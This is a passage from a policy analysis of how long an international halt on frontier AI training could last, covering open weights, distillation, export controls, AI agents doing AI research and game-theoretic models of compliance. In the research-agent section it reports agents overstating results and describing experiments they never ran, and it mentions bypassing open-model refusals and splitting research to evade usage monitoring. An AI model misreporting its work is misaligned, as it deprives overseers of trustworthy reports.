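Published weights are hard to recall because no single party controls the copies. The K2-Horizon licence lets anyone use and redistribute the models, and the largest is a 758-gigabyte file, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Other companies already run open models on their own servers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. A court could order Fireworks to delete its copies, but nobody has a list of who else has them. Governments could still stop new releases, though Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it,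 according to Mozilla.

The easiest way to use published weights is to run the model unchanged. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so it needs at least 19 H100s just to hold it in memory. MIRI's draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. But that limit is measured in computing power, so 11 H200s, which are as fast as H100s and have more memory, could hold the same weights and stay under the limit. The largest K2-Horizon model would fit on three H100s. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

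A halt would leave today's open models in circulation. In October, Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Built-in refusals do little to prevent this, because the person running the model can bypass them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also notes that no one controls access to such models.

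Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, takes more hardware, but far less than training a new one from scratch. The last stage of training for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 330 billion tokens and roughly 5×10^22 FLOP, which is 2% of the compute used in the text-prediction stages. Sixteen H100s could do that many operations in about three months, but they would have only about a fifth of the memory needed to adjust all the weights in the usual way. A developer would have to adjust only a small part of the weights or accept a much slower run.

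Several recent advances in open models came from training existing models further. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining mostly on code, and applied reinforcement learning to make a programming model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did," the company wrote, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

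Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and comparing the two gives some idea of how much progress post-training can bring. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, the model matched the closed frontier of 95 days earlier. About 100 days later, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from the start of September. By this measure, Moonshot covered around 130 days of frontier progress in 100 days without training a new base model. The measure relies on public benchmarks, and Moonshot could study and imitate new closed models released during those months. A halt would end such releases, and post-training might stall near the level of the existing closed models. Even so, a cap that counted only new pretraining would miss most of this progress.

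Training a model better than any that exists is much harder, and public knowledge helps least with it. According to Epoch AI's database, the leading open models from late 2025 and early 2026 used about 4 to 6×10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. Their developers reached a level that others had already shown to be possible. Going further requires new methods, and Ho observes that the most notable ones, such as large language models based on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. DeepSeek is a partial exception, as Ho credits it with several original ways to save compute. A shortage of chips may even encourage such work.

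### The people who know how

Scher estimates that governments would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of important researchers, but a secret project to break the halt might need fewer. A small academic group imitated AlphaFold 2, and a secret project could start with published weights and code.

The strongest researchers probably work mostly at the American companies with the most compute, which can pay the most. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. He guesses that pay is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

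A halt that applied only to the United States would remove much of that attraction. Researchers who could no longer do their work legally at home might continue it abroad, and a country not covered by the halt would have a strong reason to hire them. Staff now move from leaders to followers, as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and also from followers to leaders, as from universities with little compute to companies with a lot. Ho therefore doubts that these moves help followers much more than leaders. If the leaders had stopped, almost all the benefit would go to the followers.

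Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of which methods worked at large scale and which failed. They also take tacit skills, learned by practice and never fully written down. They leave behind the chips and, if security works, the weights. Knowing what failed may be especially valuable because it saves experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute.

The number of capable people could also grow during a halt. The K2 Team presents its models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights as accessible platforms for research on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the saved checkpoints let a student start from any stage of the models' training. MIRI's draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough for a great deal of practice. Only the draft's separate ban on research would restrict it. Practice on small models does not teach everything about running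 a cluster of 100,000 chips, but it would maintain a supply of people who understand the basic methods.

### Export controls on China as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Papers and open weights kept reaching China, and developers there could still query American models. This is the closest existing case to an experiment in limiting hardware while knowledge spreads.

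The American lead did not grow much. Finke assumes a lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average for the period since 2023. The measurements don't show a change as dramatic as the one DW (2026) describes, in which China went from up to five years behind to just a few months. Recent tests give conflicting results on whether the gap is closing. CAISI found a gap of eight months for one Chinese model, and Raschka found 64 days for another. The two models were released about six months apart, but the choice of tests probably explains more of the difference.

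In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But Kimi K3 was still well behind in government tests of the cyber capabilities Amodei was describing.

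The Chinese companies did this with much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways companies with so little compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He finds little reason to think that inventing methods favours companies short of compute. Copying helps, but leaders can copy too, and by the time a follower has finished a new training run, the leader has had months to advance. Of the three, distillation most clearly favours whoever is behind.

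In the simplest form of distillation, the follower sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller models needed much less pretraining compute to reach a given score. Ho describes the reduction as "multiple orders of magnitude", which means a factor of hundreds or more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reduction was only several-fold. Ability also fell with model size. On a harder mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, the trained model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

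Distillation saves less across a wide range of abilities. Ho treats the sixfold reduction in training data for one open model, Olmo 3, as an upper limit on what distillation contributed there. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation can use a modest amount of data. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax's alleged 10 million or more exchanges would amount to perhaps 100 billion tokens. Reasoning across many kinds of tasks seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to distillation.

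If a halt left existing models in use, as MIRI's would, followers could keep learning from the best ones through distillation and would approach the level at which the leaders had stopped. Governments that allow public access to a model should therefore expect others to come close to matching it, unless they also limit who can use it or how much.

The export controls have serious weaknesses as evidence about a real halt. China kept smuggling in chips, renting computing power abroad and making some chips of its own. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has changed little, and he thinks this is why the capability gap has not changed much either. If so, the controls have shown that a country with perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute can stay within a year of the leader, but not what happens when a country loses most of its chips. The controls may also have had too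 little time to take full effect. American companies are now building data centres with millions of chips, and Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

The leaders also kept advancing, publishing some of their methods and selling access to their models, and each new release showed followers what was possible. A halt would end that guidance. The Chinese record therefore supports short estimates of catch-up time, such as MIRI's estimate of six months if America halted, but it is poor evidence of how quickly China would advance after catching up.

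MIRI also estimated that a joint American and Chinese halt would last a couple of years before the next country caught up. That now looks somewhat long, because Abu Dhabi's K2-Horizon is only about a year behind on programming and multi-step tasks, by the rough comparison with GLM-5.2, and all its methods are public. However, the United Arab Emirates imports its advanced chips, and the United States and China together could cut off the supply.

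## Whether existing AI models could continue the research

A halt on training would leave existing models running, and these models can now write research code, run experiments and propose new methods. Plans such as MIRI's back up a compute cap with a ban on research. Such a ban works by stopping people from doing research, so it achieves less if a small group can have many copies of a model do the work instead. How much less depends on what the models can do without skilled people to direct them and without the computing budgets that AI companies now have.

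### Tests of AI systems as researchers

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software, are strongest where a program can score the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, an automated search by agents has already beaten a human baseline. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and then test agents on a harder task. They took two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented chips for experiments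 and full access to the web. Researchers from the original teams graded the results on the conference's six-point scale.

The two papers scored two and one, both clear rejections, but not because the agents failed at the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors.

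Their judgement was much worse. Both agents began with ideas close to those of the original researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

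Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. It is also unclear how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these, and how much on steadily improving a measurable result. The second kind of work matters a great deal for a compute cap, because a program can check whether a change achieves a lower loss with the same compute.

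*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. A measurable goal evidently does not help much when reaching it takes a new idea, though a test built around one method cannot show how often a new idea is needed.

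The models' best result comes from *TasteVal*, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published the same month. It isolates the choice of experiments by having the same coding agent run them for everyone. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided what to try and drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. A halt would make compute for experiments scarce, so this is the most worrying test result for anyone designing a halt.

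Choosing well within a given task is a different skill from judging which task is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the views of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5, which may partly explain the contrast with *TasteVal*.

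Someone also has to check what the agents report. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, proposed by scientists at American national laboratories in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. The agents wrote 135 papers. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in their runs, so the problem is not universal. But a secret project with few experts would struggle to tell real discoveries from false ones.

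### What the companies report

Inside the leading companies, agents work alongside people who can supply the judgement the agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

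OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference.

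Longer tasks still need supervision. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact level.

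Heavy use of AI agents does not necessarily speed up progress. Anthropic has said that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In the *Notes* of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa infers from this only that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR has since tried to measure the effect on progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

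Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

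Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This does not show that similar acceleration could happen with little compute, because Anthropic's researchers had a great deal of it throughout, both to run agents and to test ideas. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a halt would create one.

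### Research with little compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives some idea of how tight that bottleneck would be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The model assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

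Cotra reasons that if the pace of overall progress at Anthropic has doubled, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast, since methods are only one source of progress. By the formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. The requirement has probably risen to about ten times as much, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

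Suppose, using the same formula, that AI makes researchers ten times as productive but a halt cuts their experiment compute to a hundredth. Better methods would then arrive at √(10 × 0.01), or about a third, of the rate before AI began to help. Restoring the old rate would take a hundredfold gain in labour. A hidden group with 16 H100s would face a cut in compute much deeper than a hundredfold.

The equal weighting is a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate about how far AI researchers could speed up progress rests on weaker data than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it. Agents would achieve less during a halt than the formula implies if extra thought is a poor substitute for testing ideas, and more if they can pick the right experiments. Counted as extra compute, the 2.3-fold advantage in *TasteVal* would speed up research by about half, a substantial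 gain but small next to the loss from a hundredfold cut in compute.

The tenfold gain in labour would probably shrink too. It currently multiplies the work of skilled people, and a research ban would remove most of them. It also depends on a lot of inference. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, whereas Ho estimates that a junior researcher there earns about $1,400 per working day.

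However, a halt that left data centres open would make this kind of labour cheaper for anyone allowed to use them, because chips that had been training new models could run old ones instead. Computing power moves easily between uses. In August, OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power its teams devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A halt that covered only the most capable systems, or only one stage of training, would probably cause a similar shift.

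A group working in secret could not safely use a company's AI service, since the company might notice the research. It would need open models, which trail the best closed models by perhaps six to eight months. The best open models are now roughly level with the closed models of last spring, about the generation that Kirgis and colleagues tested. If a halt began today, the group would therefore have models that are good at engineering but poor at research. A government that broke the agreement could get better models by ordering its own companies to hand over their private ones.

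These agents are best suited to running many small, measurable experiments. Such work would also be the hardest for a halt to prevent, because it needs so few chips. Even if a ban removed many of the researchers, agents could plausibly sustain the gains of 1.6x to 1.9x a year measured at fixed scale, and might exceed that rate. No one has tested this under conditions like those of a halt.

Over several years, though, the difficulty of finding new ideas would make the halt more durable. According to Cotra, AI has to contribute more and more labour just to sustain the faster pace. At Anthropic it can do so because the models keep improving. If a halt froze the models, their contribution would stop growing while each improvement became harder to find, and progress would slow. The main way around this would be to train an existing open model further to make it a better researcher, then use it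 to improve the next version. A halt that allowed unlimited post-training would not prevent this.

### Why a later halt would be harder to keep

Most of these limits apply to the models of 2026, and a halt that began later would leave better models available. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. In *TasteVal*, the models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would multiply it by 16, making the best model about 37 times as efficient as the human experts. That would offset a good part of a hundredfold cut in compute. The forecast is weakly supported, since it rests on less than a year of data from eight tasks. But even if progress were much slower, each year of delay would let violators do more with the same hidden cluster.

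A ban on research would also achieve less if governments delayed it. While agents depend on experts to choose problems and recognise failures, governments can slow the work by reassigning a few thousand people. Once agents can do without that help, anyone with the weights and some chips could continue the research. A government could still keep this ability from spreading widely if it halted development before an open model reached that level. If open models continue to trail closed ones by as much as they do now, it would have less than a year to act after the first closed model reached that level.

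MIRI's condition was that its agreement begin before AI could automate a substantial part of AI development. Anthropic's safety policy contains a related threshold, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Doubling the speed of research with people in charge is still well short of doing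 research without people. But MIRI wrote its condition only a year ago, and it would now be hard to argue that AI is far from automating a substantial part of AI development.

Governments might have a stronger reason to comply with a later halt, because the dangers would be more obvious. But they would also have more reason to cheat, because a state that secretly used a capable research model would gain more from it than it could today.

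If existing models can do the research themselves, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use those models, which is far more intrusive. Inspectors can find a large training run by its building and power supply without knowing what work is done inside, but even the largest open model can run on a handful of chips. From outside, an agent improving a training method looks the same as one writing ordinary software.

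Telling forbidden research apart from permitted work requires reading what users ask for and what the models produce, which is technically possible when a company hosts the model. OpenAI used software to sort its own researchers' use of agents into categories such as designing experiments, building datasets and analysing results. A regulator could require similar checks on customers, but they would cover everyone who uses AI for programming, including firms with confidential code. A careful user could also evade them by dividing forbidden research into pieces that each looked harmless.

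When open models run on private hardware, no host can check what they are used for. To check this itself, a government would need to know who owned even small clusters of chips and have the power to search them.

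## Models of how long a halt could last

Measured rates of progress are not enough to show how long an agreement would last, because governments might abandon it or cheat long before better methods made it useless. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) therefore combines a model of how a country that is behind catches up with a model of when two rival governments would both rather comply than cheat. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, concludes that a pause becomes harder to keep as computing power accumulates, even if neither side's AI improves.

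### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Gan considers a leader that stops and a follower, six months behind, that continues. The follower advances through its own research and diffusion. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a constant share of the remaining gap each month, so diffusion helps a lot while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes.

Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader has stopped, the gap changes at the rate

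dG/dt = −a − δG

If the gap is G₀ at the start, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. People usually express a lead as the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its present speed, which is G₀/(a + δG₀). The catch-up time divided by the lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is close to 1 for a follower that learns almost nothing from the leader and rises without limit as the follower depends more on copying.

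At u = 3.9 the ratio is 2, so the follower needs twelve months to close a six-month lead. It covers about 70% of the distance in the first six months. By then diffusion has faded and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed, so the remaining 30% takes another six months. On this reasoning, MIRI's estimate that an American halt would gain around six months is too low if China relies heavily on American work.

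But the twelve months are an input to the model. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated what share of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to be true. Nobody has measured the actual share. The full version of the model, which also lets compute grow and AI speed up research, requires 81%. The simpler equations above give 80% for a six-month lead, 94% for four months and 58% for eight.

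### When two governments would keep to a pause

In the second model, each government chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan's example gives both governments the same payoffs:

| A government's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers by assuming that each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both countries pause, Gan puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, subtracts 0.2 for the burden of pausing, and assumes each country expects half the control, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A government that breaks out successfully faces a 20% chance of catastrophe and has 0.8 subtracted for development, but it takes all the control, so its payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In an open race, the chance of catastrophe is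 40% and each side gets 1.0. Both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring can change this. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. If they find it in time, the other government restarts its own programme, and both countries are back in a race worth 1.0 to each. The time available is the response window, w. The chance that a violator escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

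e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. If the window is half as long, inspectors have to find violations twice as fast.

Governments will also pay only so much for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 more from cooperation than from a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times m per country, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Combining the two limits gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If there is less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the gain from cooperating.

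If the follower cheats, the response window is its catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. Gan assumes that both countries' AI stays frozen during the pause while their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

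If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window shrinks to 3.45 months and cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that because Gan's 36-month pause would end before a follower could catch up. With a longer pause, the same equations give a limit of about month 37.

In this model, an agreement is supportable if neither government has an incentive to cheat, which is a much lower standard than making cheating unlikely to succeed. At the start of the pause, m only has to be 0.032. Inspectors would then need 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and a government that cheated would have a 68% chance of going undetected for the 12-month window and succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and both countries would pay for that only if the price were less than a third of what Gan assumes. Governments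 that thought a single breakout could be decisive would probably want at least that much assurance.

### How much the date depends on the assumptions

Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. The table shows how much the limit changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
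|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress | 8.0 |
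| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |
| The countries have equal AI, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Going from automated coding to AI better than any human expert takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

The model's results depend heavily on the diffusion share. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In the example, a share of 81% means that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese companies have about a tenfold compute handicap, which would give them 10% of the leader's compute and about a third of its speed. Interpolating between Gan's cases gives a catch-up time of about eight and a half months for such a follower, with cooperation supportable only until about month 6. This estimate may overstate the follower's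 speed, because compute is not the only limit on Chinese research.

The risks in the payoff table are also milder than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a 36-month joint pause 2.3% of the time. With those risks, a government that discovered a violation early on would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill its own people. Its threat to restart the race is not credible until safety research has made a race survivable, so cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, cooperation is worth so little that the limit falls to month 0.1. In this model, fear of AI supports an agreement only when the risk is neither too low nor too high, because the only punishment for cheating is to restart the race.

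The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and nobody reacts for the full 36 months, it overtakes the halted leader but then advances slowly, because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. If what matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains nothing by cheating and the 18.9-month limit disappears. The limit applies only if a country can do something irreversible with a short lead, such as disabling its rival's data centres. Advances in cyberattack make that conceivable, but Gan does not model it.

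A violation by the leader is harder to analyse. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### If chip production also stopped

The response window in Gan's model shortens because compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales that Epoch AI has measured. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the rest of Gan's equations stayed the same, the follower's catch-up time would not fall to 6.89 months until about month 31.

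If the follower's research capacity did not grow, the catch-up time would start at about 15 months and stay there. By this measure, a pause that also stopped chip production could last indefinitely. Over the first year, however, preventing the follower from copying helps more. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Compute growth is the main factor only in pauses of several years.

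However, better methods would help a secret programme much as more chips would, and Gan's equations do not include them. In the experiments at fixed scale, efficiency improved by 1.6x to 1.9x a year. If these gains count as extra compute, a pause with no new chips would reach the critical window after about 5.3 years at the lower rate and 3.8 years at the higher one. That is two to three times as long as in Gan's example, but no longer indefinite. If a ban on research slowed the discovery of new methods, the pause would take longer still to reach that window.

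Gan also assumes that the follower can use all its research compute in secret, which would be impossible if inspectors were watching its data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If a violator could use only the remaining 1.5%, and that stock did not grow, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months. Even this is probably too short, because the equations assume the violator can still copy the leader's work at full speed, and copying also takes compute. The number of chips a country can hide therefore matters at least as much as the size of its rival's lead.

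### What freezing compute would do to research

The AI Futures Project has instead studied how fast AI would advance if compute stopped growing but research remained legal. Its simulation, the AI Futures Model, does not cover whether governments would comply.

In one run of the model, using the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, AI fully automated coding in 2030 and superintelligence followed 16 months later. When the compute used for experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, coding was not fully automated until 2039, making the wait about four times as long. Superintelligence then took well over five more years.

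This result depends mainly on how much researchers need experiments. From interviews and surveys, the group estimates that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, close to the 3.2 times implied by Gan's square root. A hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles productivity. On these figures, growing compute accounts for roughly 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. If compute stopped growing, better methods would still appear, but at about half the usual rate on average over the next 12 years. Training runs would also stop getting bigger, which removes about half of the remaining progress, so the overall pace falls to a quarter of the usual rate.

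A later freeze would achieve much less. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, then under the same settings, automated coding would arrive in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze. The step to superintelligence would still take four years, about three times as long as without a freeze. A freeze leaves all existing chips in use, and by 2029 there would be enough of them to finish most of the work. As of August 2026, AI Futures Project members' median dates for automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the earlier dates are right, a freeze that began now would have an effect similar to the 2029 freeze.

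Removing chips would slow progress more than freezing their number. In a modified version of the simulation, cutting a company's research and training compute to a tenth and holding it there made later progress about six times slower than a freeze alone (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes an even stronger dependence on compute. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, counted in the time they would take a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so freezing compute would eventually stop steady progress. But the model assumes that compute is the only input to the discovery of better methods, which excludes the possibility that AI researchers could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project gives labour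 a small role, which is enough to keep progress going at a quarter of its usual speed.

In the online discussion of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July, a contributor to the plan guessed that severely limiting the supply of compute, without restricting research on methods, would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The 2027 run supports the lower end of that range, with superintelligence delayed by at least 13 years, but the 2029 run gives a delay of less than four years.

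### The five-year pause in Plan A

*AI 2040* proposes Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and then raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

The planners keep the pause to this length partly because they doubt that an agreement would last. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a country using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The falling cost of training would also eventually make it impossible to rule out secret projects. Both points suggest that the whole agreement could last a decade or two at most. They are the planners' judgements, and so are the lead and catch-up time that Gan used, so the two analyses are not independent.

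A five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but compute would grow much more slowly under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, or about 1.3x to 2x. Under Gan's equations, cooperation remains supportable for about 11 years at the lowest growth rate, 5.4 years at the middle rate and 3.5 years at the highest. At the middle rate, a five-year pause would be about as long as the model allows.

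By 2035, though, the leader might no longer be six months ahead. Plan A makes research on new methods public, and Forethought notes that it also narrows the gap in compute. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. If the two countries had equal AI, and a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive, cooperation would be supportable for only about 3.7 years at the middle growth rate. If a six-month lead were decisive, cooperation would not be supportable at all at Gan's price for monitoring.

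Effective inspection would make these estimates too pessimistic, since a violator could not use most of its chips in secret. The violator could still openly seize its monitored data centres, though the other side would know at once. Plan A proposes to deter this by threatening to destroy the violator's data centres, a harsher punishment than returning to a race, and it places each country's data centres where its rival can reach them. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat, because both countries would lose their data centres and the violator could copy its improved models elsewhere before the attack. In Gan's model, too, a threat deters only if the country making it would be better off carrying it out than waiting.

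### What such models can establish

Gan's most reliable result is that countries have less time to respond as compute grows, even though the visible gap between their AI systems stays the same. This holds in every variant where they have any time to respond at the start. A government that judged an agreement's safety by its lead in capability would therefore miss the main change. Chips also matter in all the models. A pause lasts longer if potential violators have fewer of them, and a freeze gains more time if it begins before most of the necessary compute exists.

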